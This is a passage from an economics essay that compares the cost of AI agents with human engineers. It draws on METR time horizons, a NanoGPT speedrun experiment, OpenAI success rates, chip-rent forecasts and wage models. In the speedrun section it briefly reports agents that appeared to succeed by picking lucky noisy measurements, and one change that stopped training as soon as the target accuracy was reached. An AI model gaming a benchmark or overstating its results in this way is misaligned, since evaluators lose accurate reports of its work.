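METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the success rate of each model falls as tasks get longer. METR fits a smooth curve to the results and reads off the length at which it crosses 50%. A simpler model, which Ord had proposed earlier in 2025, treats failure like radioactive decay. If an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work, its success rate halves with every extra time horizon. With a horizon of h and a task of length t,

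q = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a five-hour horizon then completes half of all five-hour tasks, a quarter of ten-hour tasks and 0.4% of forty-hour tasks. Combining this with the break-even condition gives the longest task for which the machine is worth using:

t = h × log2(1 / (r + k/R)).

The table shows the result in multiples of the time horizon, with k = 1. The last column uses a review time of 15% per attempt.

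| Price of a machine hour | Longest worthwhile task with no review | Longest worthwhile task with review |
|---|---|---|
| $45 | 1.5 horizons | 1.0 horizon |
| $18 | 2.8 horizons | 1.8 horizons |
| $2 | 6.0 horizons | 2.6 horizons |
| $0.20 | 9.3 horizons | 2.7 horizons |
| Free | No limit | 2.7 horizons |

Without review, cutting the price from $2 to 20 cents extends the limit from 6 horizons to 9.3. With review, the same cut makes almost no difference, because the reviewer's time already costs more than the computation. Doubling the time horizon doubles every limit in the table. Once computation is fairly cheap, a more reliable model is therefore worth much more to an employer than a cheaper one.

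Splitting a long task into parts can reduce the cost of computation. With a five-hour horizon, an agent succeeds in 3.6% of attempts at a 24-hour task, so it needs about 28 attempts on average. If the task is divided into twelve two-hour parts, the agent succeeds in 76% of attempts at each part. At $2 an hour, the expected cost of computation falls from about $1,340 to $63. This works only if someone can specify and check each part separately, which adds to v.

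The decay model is probably too pessimistic for long tasks. People's success rates fall much more slowly than it predicts as tasks get longer, presumably because people notice and correct their mistakes. Agents that do the same would also do better than it predicts. A failed attempt may also leave useful work behind. The model is hard to test on the newest agents because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

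### METR's expenditure horizon

Some work has no clear line between success and failure. A program can always run a little faster, so the relevant measure is how much improvement a given budget buys. In July 2026, METR proposed comparing agents and humans on such work by an expenditure horizon, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

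Such a crossing point exists because agents tend to make quick progress and then stall. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches may fill its first basket faster than a person but can't fill a second from the same tree. The cost of an accepted result therefore rises as the agent spends more, whereas the formula for C uses the same cost for every success. If agents stop stalling, there will be no crossing point and the measure will no longer apply.

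METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100s. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026 through 82 records, most of them improvements of a few per cent or less.

METR estimated the cost of a human improvement by interviewing two leading contestants about six of their records. These records took 142 hours of work and added up to a gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked a language model to estimate the effort behind every record, and raised its estimates by 58% because they were lower than the contestants' own. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

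The human cost rightly includes failures. One contestant spent 25 hours on a record, about 20 of them on ideas that did not work. But the figure excludes the work of researchers whose published ideas the contestants borrowed, and it relies on the contestants' memory of their hours.

METR then gave six models the record from March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. The agents could test their ideas on 32 H100s. METR reran their solutions to check whether the improvements were real.

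| Model | Real improvement | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

The other two models also had horizons above zero, and the horizons of the four that made progress ranged from about $600 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had seemed to improve the program during their runs only because they selected lucky results from noisy measurements. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would buy an improvement of about 4%.

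Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only the tokens would have underestimated the cost of the agents' work by a factor of 3 to 10. Human contestants spent much less on experiments, about $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records, and one said that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". METR thought its agents ran experiments wastefully because they had constant access to so many chips. It expected better software to lower the cost, but not to change the horizons dramatically or produce much larger improvements, because the agents' progress had levelled off.

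Some of the improvements would also have failed human review. The contest's maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's was good enough to accept, which reduces the two improvements to about 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer liked a faster way of loading data GPT-5.5 had found, but rejected changes tuned too closely to the exact target, including one that stopped training as soon as the model reached the required accuracy.

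The horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. METR's ranking of models is more reliable than the dollar figures, though the top two models switch places at the lowest price.

An employer who can use both an agent and a person should switch from the agent to the person before the expenditure horizon. At the horizon, the two have achieved the same total improvement, but the agent has usually been making slower progress for some time. The best time to switch is when the next dollar would buy as much improvement from a person as from the agent. METR did not test people and agents working together, which could do better than either alone. Newer models released since then, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, may have longer horizons.

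### Success rates in OpenAI's own research

More recent figures come from everyday work instead of a contest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks from the company's researchers. EconoTimes reports the results in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The table adds the R required at each success rate if k = 1 and reviewing an attempt takes 15% of the task's length.

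| Task | Success without human help | R needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 human hours, March 2026 | 23% | 12.5 |
| 2 to 4 human hours, October 2026 | 46% | 3.2 |
| 4 to 8 human hours, March 2026 | 13% | None high enough |
| 4 to 8 human hours, October 2026 | 35% | 5 |
| Monitoring training runs, August to October | 79% | 1.6 |
| Writing code that runs models for users, August to October | 25% | 10 |

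Under these assumptions, agents working alone on the longer tasks in March would have wasted money even if computation were free. By October, they would have broken even at an R of 5. An agent that costs $18 an hour has an R of 6.9 against the baseline engineer, who costs $125 an hour. At the October success rates, it would save money on every kind of task except writing the code that runs models. At $45 an hour, it would save money only on monitoring. OpenAI's researchers cost much more than $125 an hour, so agents could cost more and still save money there.

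The October success rates also fall more slowly with task length than the decay model implies. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take about three hours, the model predicts 21% for six-hour tasks, but the measured rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. This may be because researchers hand over only the long tasks they expect an agent to manage. OpenAI similarly warns that some of the improvement since March may reflect changes in what researchers chose to delegate.

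Counting only unaided successes understates the agents' value, because an attempt that needs human help can still save time. If a researcher spends half an hour correcting an agent and an hour checking the result of a six-hour task, v is 0.25. If the help makes the attempt succeed, R has to exceed only 1.3.

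## How the prices of compute and labour respond

The baseline's cost ratio (R) of 62.5 depends on prices from a market in which no chip can do an engineer's whole job. If software that could do the job became widely available, companies would rent more chips. Chip rents would rise, engineers' wages would fall, or both, until an extra chip-hour cost about as much as the human work it replaced and R was about 1. Any saving would therefore last only until competitors had the software too.

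### Dwarkesh Patel's argument for expensive chips

Dwarkesh Patel argued in July 2026 that much of the adjustment would come through higher rents. He pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, while the leading AI companies' computing capacity had only tripled each year. If both trends continued, Anthropic would have to earn 3.3 times as much from each unit of computation every year. It could do so by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers, but AI companies would rather use them to train better models. Without that shift, its profit margin or the price of computation would have to rise.

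He thought margins alone could not rise enough. He put Anthropic's margin on its Fable models at more than 80%. At 80%, revenue is five times the cost of the computation. Multiplying that by 3.3 would make revenue 16.7 times the cost, a margin of 94%, which he found hard to believe in a competitive market. Much of the extra revenue would therefore go to the owners of the chips.

Chip rents had already started to rise. The spot price, which customers pay to rent chips without a long contract, was more than 40% above its February low. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. That is about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot price for those chips and five to six times what SemiAnalysis estimates a large cloud company spends to own and run them.

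Dwarkesh estimates that an H100 able to replace a human engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year. At $250,000, the rent would be $28.54 an hour, which is 15 times the spot price when he wrote and about 10 times the $2.74 that customers were paying in October. The rent could be even higher if employers had enough work to keep the chip busy at night.

He expected expensive chips to favour the best models. Suppose a good model needs one chip-hour for a task and a weaker model needs two. At $2 per chip-hour, the good model saves its user $2, so its developer can charge up to $2 more per task. At $20 per chip-hour, the developer can charge up to $20 more. Uses that earn little per chip, such as short entertainment videos, would become too expensive.

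### How quickly chip supply can grow

High rents encourage manufacturers to make more chips, and if supply grows fast enough, rents fall again. Dwarkesh estimated that three things together triple computing capacity each year:

- Better chip technology multiplies it by 1.4.
- New factories multiply it by 1.2.
- AI companies take over production capacity that used to make chips for phones and other devices, which multiplies it by 1.8.

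The last source of growth, AI's rising share of chip production, will run out. He expected AI's share of production on the 3-nanometre process, which makes many of the most advanced chips, to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Going from 86% to 100% would add only another 16%. Once the share stops rising, capacity would grow by a factor of 1.4 × 1.2, or about 1.7, a year. New factories cannot easily make up the difference, because they need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on a chip. He expected the supply of these machines to limit factory growth until at least 2030.

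The threefold estimate agrees with Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, discussed the shortage with Dwarkesh in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. Dwarkesh estimated that $6 billion of factory investment adds capacity to make a gigawatt of AI chips a year, and that each gigawatt of running chips earns about $100 billion a year. Within five years, the chips from such a factory would have earned more than $1 trillion. He couldn't see why investors would pass up that opportunity.

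Dylan Patel answered that they would not, but that the signal takes years to travel down the supply chain. The company that makes the mirrors for EUV machines had only recently accepted that it needed to supply enough for 100 machines a year by 2030, and he thought even this was too few. He said he thought anyone who could buy an EUV machine for $400 million should hold it and resell it for over $1 billion.

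He was much more cautious about rents. Computation cost $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, and Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. SpaceX could charge $25 million or more because it had built its data centres before looking for a customer. Most builders need a signed contract before they can borrow the money, so they sell capacity early at lower prices. He therefore expected that most computation would still sell for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027, at most twice the current price. R would be 31 if chip rents doubled from the baseline's $2, and 12.5 if they rose fivefold to match the most that Anthropic had earned.

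These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Dylan Patel was predicting average contract prices for a particular year, while the fifteenfold increase depends on software that does not exist yet.

### Who keeps the gain

Several readers of Dwarkesh's post objected that it confused value with price. A chip that does $250,000 of work is worth up to $250,000 to its user, but competition may let the user pay far less. Dylan Patel gave this view some support when he told Dwarkesh that users still kept most of the value AI models created. He cited the trading firm Jane Street and Meta's advertising business, which he believed gained far more from the models than AI companies earned in profit.

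Competition between AI companies doesn't necessarily make chips cheap, though. If several developers have equally good engineering software, none can charge much extra for it, but all of them need chips to run it and will bid against each other for a limited supply. The gain then goes to whoever owns the chips. One reader gave the example of Bitcoin mining, where profits at times went to the makers of specialised chips because miners could not get enough of them. Users keep the gain only if there are enough chips for all the work worth doing at a low price.

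The readers also disputed the salary used in the argument. Engineers earn $250,000 in the United States partly because living there is expensive and immigration is restricted, and neither factor applies to chips. More importantly, the salary reflects how scarce engineers are now. Dwarkesh had anticipated this objection and was not sure it was right. Economists generally find that skilled immigration does not reduce wages in the long run, because a larger workforce can specialise and produces more new ideas. He thought ten million artificial engineers might have the same effect.

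One reply to Dwarkesh's comparison with immigration was that immigrants arrive slowly, which gives other workers time to move into new specialities, whereas a company can copy software as quickly as it can find chips. Another was that immigrants spend their wages and so create demand for other people's work, while artificial workers buy nothing. The second reply is weaker, because the owners of the chips receive the rent and can spend it.

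The best-supported objection is that even if the price of a chip-hour rises, the price of a given piece of work can fall if new models need less computation for it. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that H100 rents rose 6.7% in a month, while the average price of a token fell 39%. Some of that fall probably reflects customers moving to cheaper models rather than price cuts, since use of two inexpensive Chinese models increased. But the fall still makes it unlikely that today's simple uses of AI will become unaffordable, as Dwarkesh expected they would.

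Dwarkesh acknowledged that people who predict shortages have often been wrong. In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a set of metals would become more expensive over the following decade, and lost. Dwarkesh thought chips were different because manufacturers cannot expand supply as easily as mines can, and buyers have fewer substitutes.

### A small supply-and-demand example

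How far rents rise and wages fall depends on how much more engineering work companies buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is 2, companies buy about 2% more when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose one million engineers work 2,000 hours a year each, for a total of 2 billion hours at $125. Software then appears that lets an H100 do the same work. Each chip works 8,760 hours a year, and other users will always pay $2 an hour for it. The engineers keep working at whatever wage they can get. If S is the new total number of hours, in billions, the price of an hour's engineering is

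$125 × (2 / S)^(1/ε).

The table shows the price for different numbers of chips.

| Chips doing engineering | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $125 | $125 | $125 |
| 100,000 | $60 | $87 | $104 |
| 1 million | $4 | $23 | $54 |
| 10 million available | $2 | $2.79 | $19 |

Each price in the table is both the engineer's hourly cost and the chip's hourly rent, because employers won't pay more for one than for the other. R is therefore 1 in every row except the one without chips, where it is still 62.5. With a million chips and ε = 2, rents rise 27-fold and wages fall by 57%. With ten million chips and ε = 0.5, rents do not rise and employers keep the whole gain, because there is only enough engineering work for about 1.6 million chips at $2 an hour. The rest are used for other work.

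With ε = 1, tripling the number of chips from one million to three million cuts the price from $23 to $9. Rents would stay high only if demand for engineering grew nearly as fast as the supply of chips.

Suppose more efficient software lets each of the million chips in the example run two engineers instead of one. With ε = 2, the price of engineering falls from $54 to $40 an hour, but each chip now does two hours of work per hour, so its rent rises from $54 to $80. With ε = 0.5, the price of engineering falls from $4.32 to $1.31, and the chip's rent falls from $4.32 to $2.62. The work becomes cheaper in both cases, but chips become cheaper only if demand for the work is limited.

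A machine that could do any office job would have a much larger market. Two years of threefold growth would turn the 4 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia had installed by the end of 2024 into 36 million. Running all year, they could supply as many hours as 158 million people. That would far exceed the work of a million engineers, but it would add only 16% to the work of the world's billion or so knowledge workers. With ε = 1, the price of office work would fall by about 14%, and rents would rise almost to the level of wages. Dwarkesh's argument is therefore stronger for general-purpose artificial workers than for ones that can only write software.

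### Wages tied to the cost of computation

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies the long-run result for the whole economy. His two main assumptions are that AI eventually becomes able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and that the total supply of computation grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets in which workers and chip owners are paid what their contribution adds to output.

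In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

human labour + computation / α,

where α is the computation needed to replace one unit of human labour. It plays the same role as F, with a separate value for each task. A person who does one unit of work saves the economy α units of computation, which it can use for something else. Once AI and people do the same work side by side, an employer will therefore pay the person exactly what that computation costs. In the notation used here, H equals M and R is 1.

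If a job needs 10^15 FLOP/s, which one chip supplies, and a chip rents for $2 an hour, the worker earns $2 an hour. At the same rent, a worker whose job needs 6.25 × 10^16 FLOP/s earns $125 an hour. At Dwarkesh's rent of $28.54 an hour, a worker whose job needs one chip earns $28.54 an hour. People with several skills earn the most in the job where replacing them would take the most computation.

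Restrepo separates bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed without limiting the rest of the economy. Energy production and science may be bottlenecks, and live performance and hospitality may be supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may also do some of it. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but only because people do it for less than the computation would cost, so R is below 1 for that work.

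Labour's share of total income then shrinks towards zero as computation grows. Suppose a billion workers each have skills equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^24 in total. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10^22 FLOP/s for the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. At that level, labour could still receive up to 99% of income. If capacity grew ten-thousandfold, to 10^26, labour could receive at most about 1%.

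The path to this result depends on whether computation or software is the limiting factor. If computation is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise as it does. If software is the limit, changes can be sudden. When AI learns the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, their wages drop at once to the cost of the computation that replaces them, and the price of computation may jump. A large R before the software exists resembles this second case, so an engineer's wage could stay high for years and then fall quickly.

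Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as in an economy without AI. Workers could, in principle, move to an area without AI and produce as much as before, so in an efficient economy their work must be worth at least that much. Wages in one occupation could still fall to $2 an hour, but if this happened to workers as a whole, goods would have to become so cheap that $2 bought at least as much as their old wages did.

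### Disputed assumptions in the wage models

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question whether workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but the economy is already partly automated, and workers could lose as it becomes fully automated. The proof also assumes that labour and computation are the only scarce inputs. If AI companies need the same land, energy or minerals as everyone else, workers in the area without AI might not be able to afford them. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their labour is worth.

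Critics also object that Restrepo takes the growth of computation as given. Companies build chips only if they expect to earn enough from them, and hardware may not keep getting cheaper as quickly as it has. If AI remains more expensive than people at many tasks, companies may never build enough chips to automate them. They cite an estimate that employing people for visual tasks would remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

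Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) deals with part of this problem. In this model, investment in chips and research makes AI more capable, AI increases output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. Building capacity quickly costs more than building it slowly. The model assumes that displaced workers either all move to tasks that AI cannot do or all leave the labour force, though the real outcome would probably fall between these extremes. It also assumes that a single planner makes all investment decisions for the good of society, so it cannot show whether chip makers, AI companies or users would keep the gain.

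Wages could hold up better in jobs that involve physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes Restrepo's assumptions so that physical tasks take far more computation to automate than intellectual ones. If the difference is large enough, people keep doing physical tasks for a long time and labour keeps a substantial share of income. Wages would then hold up better for engineers who inspect bridges than for those who design them on a computer.

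Checking AI's work may also become more valuable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of doing measurable work falls towards the cost of computation, while the cost of verifying it remains tied to human time. In the model, profits move to people and companies that can check results or accept liability for them. This would raise the cost of an accepted result. If reviewers' pay doubled and the price of computation stayed the same, the cost of an accepted hour of work would rise from the baseline of $41.50 to $79.

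### Compute bills larger than payrolls

Some companies already spend more on AI than on the people who use it, which seems to contradict the calculations in which machine work is cheaper. The headline of Rogelberg's *'The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee'* comes from a remark that Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, made about his own team in April 2026. Uber's chief technology officer said that the company had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April, after encouraging employees to compete on leaderboards.

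The Nvidia remark is weak evidence about the cost of replacing people. A deep learning team needs a great deal of computation to train and test models, whether or not agents write its code. A physics laboratory may also spend more on its particle accelerator than on its physicists, but that does not make the accelerator an expensive substitute for them. Uber's employees used more AI than the company had planned for, but this does not show how much each task cost.

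OpenAI's figures are more useful because they measure the use of agents. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. The baseline engineer costs $1,000 for an eight-hour day, so the median researcher's agents cost as much as 2.4 such engineers.

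$2,400 buys 53 to 133 hours of work from an agent running a top model, at the API prices of $18 to $45 an hour estimated earlier. An engineer would charge $6,700 to $16,700 for the same number of hours. If 46% of the agent's attempts succeed, as OpenAI estimated for tasks of two to four hours, the completed work costs $39 to $98 an hour before review. That is less per hour than the engineer charges, although the total bill is higher than the engineer's pay.

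Review time could change this result. If reviewing each attempt takes 15% as long as the attempt itself, checking 53 agent-hours of work takes a full eight-hour day, and checking 133 takes 20 hours. A researcher at the upper end must therefore be checking the work much faster, using other agents to check it, or leaving some of it unchecked.

List prices also overstate what OpenAI pays to run its chips. If its ratio of costs to prices matched Dylan Patel's figures for Anthropic, $2,400 of use at list prices would cost OpenAI $480 to $720. But if customers are waiting for those chips and would pay the list price, OpenAI gives up $2,400 in sales to let the researcher use them. Patel expects AI companies to keep a growing share of their computation for their own research because they think the research is worth more to them than the revenue they give up.

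The programmer behind OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had another large bill. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill*, it covered 100 agents, or $13,000 each. The same money would pay 62 baseline engineers for a month. If the agents ran continuously, they worked 73,000 hours, as many as 438 engineers would work in a month. That comes to about $18 an hour, so R is 7. An optimised setup would have cost $300,000 for the same hours, or about $4 an hour, which gives an R of 30. If the agents worked only as many hours as a person, the original bill comes to $78 an hour and R is 1.6.

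### Why cheaper work can increase spending

Total spending is the unit price multiplied by the number of units. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. If the price per token had fallen by 90% over that period, the bill would still have grown more than fivefold. Token use has continued to grow since. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the researchers' use at API prices.

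Part of this growth is possible because one person can direct several agents at once. More than 10% of the users Johnston and colleagues studied had at least three agents running together at some point each week. Hiring a second engineer costs an employer another $250,000, but an employee can start a second agent in seconds, often without seeing the price.

Whether lower prices increase total spending depends on the same elasticity, ε, as in the example with a million engineers, who together earn $250 billion a year at the start. Adding a million chips raises total spending on engineering to $580 billion if ε is 2, leaves it unchanged if ε is 1, and reduces it to $46 billion if ε is 0.5. EconoTimes reported that across the AI market in November 2026, customers used 79% more tokens at prices 39% lower, and spent 8% more. These figures aren't enough to calculate the elasticity, because use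 would have grown somewhat even without lower prices.

In an essay in early 2025, Epoch AI argued that whether more efficient AI raises or lowers spending on chips depends on how well AI can substitute for other things people buy, especially labour. Many commentators at the time expected DeepSeek's efficient models to reduce this spending. Defenders of the chip industry had cited the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource such as coal increases total consumption. Epoch AI called this misleading because efficiency often reduces consumption, as with more efficient cars, which mostly just save fuel.

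Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US output in 2000 as they became cheaper, then shrank as a share of the economy once most people had the machines they needed. AI spending could level off in the same way if chatbots remain its main use. But if AI could replace workers in general, companies might spend as much on computation as they now spend on wages. Wages were about 60% of US output and computing hardware about 0.6%, so computing's share could rise a hundredfold. This assumes that the money now spent on wages goes to computation instead of being saved through lower prices.

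Higher spending can also mean that companies are buying work they would not have paid an engineer to do. Suppose a company that buys 2,000 hours of engineering a year for $250,000 switches to agents at $18 an hour. It finds new uses for them and buys 20,000 hours, for $360,000. Its bill rises by 44% even though the hourly price has fallen by 86%. The company saves $107 an hour only on the original 2,000 hours, assuming the agents do that work equally well. The other 18,000 hours were not worth $125 each to the company, or it would have hired more engineers, so valuing them at an engineer's wage would greatly exaggerate its gain.

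## Which assumptions change the answer most

An employer who gets the software before anyone else still pays today's rents and salaries, so the cost ratio at fixed prices matters. The baseline ratio of 62.5 is too high a starting point. With a utilisation of 0.3 and a productive share of 0.7, a machine hour costs $6.67 and a productive human hour costs $179, so the ratio R is about 27.

### Turning the product into a sum

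Let g stand for team and speed effects, with g = 1 when one agent does one person's job at that person's pace. The full formula is

R = g × W × P × u / (T × e × p × F).

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

log R = log g + log W + log P + log u − log T − log e − log p − log F.

Every input has the same weight in the sum, apart from its sign, so each one matters in proportion to its uncertainty in orders of magnitude. CCMMF's *Local Sensitivity Analysis*, a guide for soil carbon modellers, warns that sensitivity alone can mislead. An input that strongly affects a model's output will still add little to the error of a forecast if researchers have measured it hundreds of times.

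P and T can stay fixed because the manufacturer publishes P and because T is within about 10% of 2,000 hours. The table varies the other six inputs one at a time, starting from R = 27.

| Input | 90% range | R at each end | Width in orders of magnitude | Share of variance | Value at which R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent computation (F) | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 2,700 to 0.27 | 4.0 | 82% | 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
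| Utilisation (u) | 0.03 to 0.5 | 2.7 to 45 | 1.2 | 8% | 0.011 |
| Team and speed effects (g) | 0.2 to 2.4 | 5.4 to 64 | 1.1 | 6% | 0.037 |
| Price of a chip-hour (p) | $1.70 to $10 | 32 to 5.4 | 0.8 | 3% | $54 |
| Cost of the employee (W) | $120,000 to $340,000 | 13 to 36 | 0.5 | 1% | $9,300 |
| Productive share (e) | 0.5 to 0.9 | 38 to 21 | 0.3 | 0.3% | None |

The range for F comes from Carlsmith's synapse count. The range for u runs from the value for chips that often sit idle to the best result on a B300. Both ends of the range for g use a parallelisation exponent of 0.4, which hurts an employer who buys many more copies and helps one who replaces a large team with a few chips that run continuously. A chip-hour cost $1.70 in October 2025 and would cost $10 if rents rose fivefold from the baseline. The range for W covers about nine in ten US software developers, judging by the salaries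 of the highest-paid and lowest-paid tenths.

Only F can reverse the answer within its range. For the machine to cost as much as the engineer, utilisation would have to fall below the low end of its range, or the engineer's cost would have to fall to $9,300 a year. No productive share could reverse the answer, because even an engineer who worked productively for every paid hour would cost $125 an hour, compared with $6.67 for the machine.

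### Where the variance comes from

The shares in the table assume that the inputs are independent and that their logarithms are normally distributed. The variance of log R is then the sum of the variances of the inputs' logarithms, each proportional to the square of the range's width on a log scale. F contributes 4² = 16 and the other five inputs contribute 3.5 in total, so F accounts for 16 / 19.5, or 82%, of the variance.

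Wider ranges for the economic inputs make little difference. If W runs from $100,000 to $1 million and p from $1.50 to $20, F's share of the variance falls to 76%. The range for F is more likely to be too narrow, since Carlsmith allowed up to a 10% chance that doing the brain's work takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. AI Impacts used a range from 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOP/s and estimated a cost between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour at 2015 prices. With that range, F would account for 97% of the variance.

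Variance shares are useful for deciding what to study next. The textbook chapter IMMM-SFA's *Sensitivity Analysis* calls this factor prioritisation, and uses factor fixing for the opposite task of finding inputs that a modeller can safely hold constant. A forecaster could fix e at 0.7 with almost no effect on the estimate of R, so another survey of how developers spend their week would barely improve that estimate.

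### Varying everything at once

A table that changes one input at a time doesn't show what happens when several are wrong together. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes changing one input at a time as the most popular method in the literature, despite its well-known faults. Saltelli (2016) gives a geometric argument against it. With ten inputs, the possible combinations form a ten-dimensional cube, and all the points tested lie inside a ball that touches its sides. The ball fills only 0.25% of the cube, so 99.75% of the combinations are left unexplored. With six inputs, 92% are left unexplored.

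This doesn't distort the ranking of R's inputs. The logarithm of R is a sum, so the effect of one input doesn't depend on the values of the others. But the table isn't enough to judge how uncertain R is. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues distinguish sensitivity analysis, which measures the relative importance of the inputs, from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.

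R is 0.0004 if all six inputs take their least favourable values and 24,000 if they all take their most favourable. Both extremes are very unlikely. If the inputs are independent, the combined 90% interval for R spans √19.5 ≈ 4.4 orders of magnitude, from about 0.02 to 500.

The middle of that interval is 3.1 rather than 27, because the starting values are optimistic compared with the ranges around them. On a log scale, the midpoint for u is 0.12, compared with a starting value of 0.3. The midpoint for rent is $4.10 instead of $2, and team effects are more likely to lower R than to raise it. The probability that the machine is cheaper is about 64%. It would be 88% if only F were uncertain and the other inputs kept their starting values.

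The break-even value of F moves in the same way, from 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s at the starting values to 3.1 × 10^15 at the midpoints. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 and geohot's of 2 × 10^16 lie between the two, so for anyone who accepts either estimate, the rent and the utilisation determine whether computation or human labour is cheaper.

Some of these ranges exist more because employers differ than because the values are unknown. A company knows what it pays its engineers and what its chips cost. But even if it knew all five inputs other than F exactly, its interval for R would shrink only from 4.4 to 4 orders of magnitude. If it instead knew only that F was 10^15, the interval would shrink to 1.9 orders of magnitude, with R between 0.36 and 27.

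### Errors that go together

Inputs are rarely independent. Their errors widen the interval when they push R in the same direction and partly cancel when they push it in opposite directions.

F and u are probably negatively correlated, which widens the range for R. A program that copies the brain closely would need a lot of computation (high F) and run badly on existing chips (low u), as the simulation on LineShine did. If the logarithms of F and u have a correlation of −0.5, the 90% interval for R grows from 0.02–500 to 0.01–900. Higher rent is partly offset by higher utilisation, because expensive new chips tend to run language models more efficiently than cheap old ones.

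Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress for Open Philanthropy shows how dependence between inputs can also move the central estimate. The model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this requires 10,000 times (4 orders of magnitude) more effective computation, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. But if full automation is easy, the gap can't be that large, because existing systems have already covered part of the distance. When a simulation drew the difficulty of full automation and the size of the gap at random and excluded impossible combinations, the median gap fell to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. This and one other change reduced the median time from five years, with best-guess inputs, to three.

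Double counting shifts the whole interval without widening it, so nothing in the result warns the forecaster. Counting the machine's night hours twice, for example, raises the midpoint from 3.1 to 14 and the probability that the machine is cheaper from 64% to 80%. Counting poor utilisation in both F and u has the opposite effect. AI Impacts, which priced the brain's operations, communication and storage separately, warned against adding the results together. Hardware bought for its communication performance also performs FLOP, so a sum would pay for the same machine twice. (Storage hardly matters to the total, since enough disk space for a brain's memories cost at most 7 cents an hour in 2015.)

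The best-documented failure of a forecast built this way is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which estimated when a developer could afford to train human-level AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the report came close on spending and the price of computation, but it expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times more efficient each year, and the actual figure was 3. Effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. On a log scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that error. The smaller errors all underestimated growth too, including the failure to account for longer training runs.

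Cotra said that algorithmic progress was the input she researched least, and her estimate came mainly from one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, a critic, pointed out that she had entered it as a single value. An input without a range accounts for none of the variance, however wrong it is. The 82% for F therefore depends on whether the other five ranges reflect the real uncertainty, and nobody has tested the range for g on a real engineering department.

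### Tasks that models can already do

F drops out when somebody has measured what an agent charges for a task and how often it succeeds. What remains is the cost of an accepted result. Let m be the price of one attempt for each human hour of the task, with q and r the success rate and the review time per attempt, as before. The human cost divided by the machine cost is then

q / (m / H + r).

If m = $6, r = 0.15 and the success rate is 50%, an accepted hour of work costs $66. The engineer costs $179, or 2.7 times as much.

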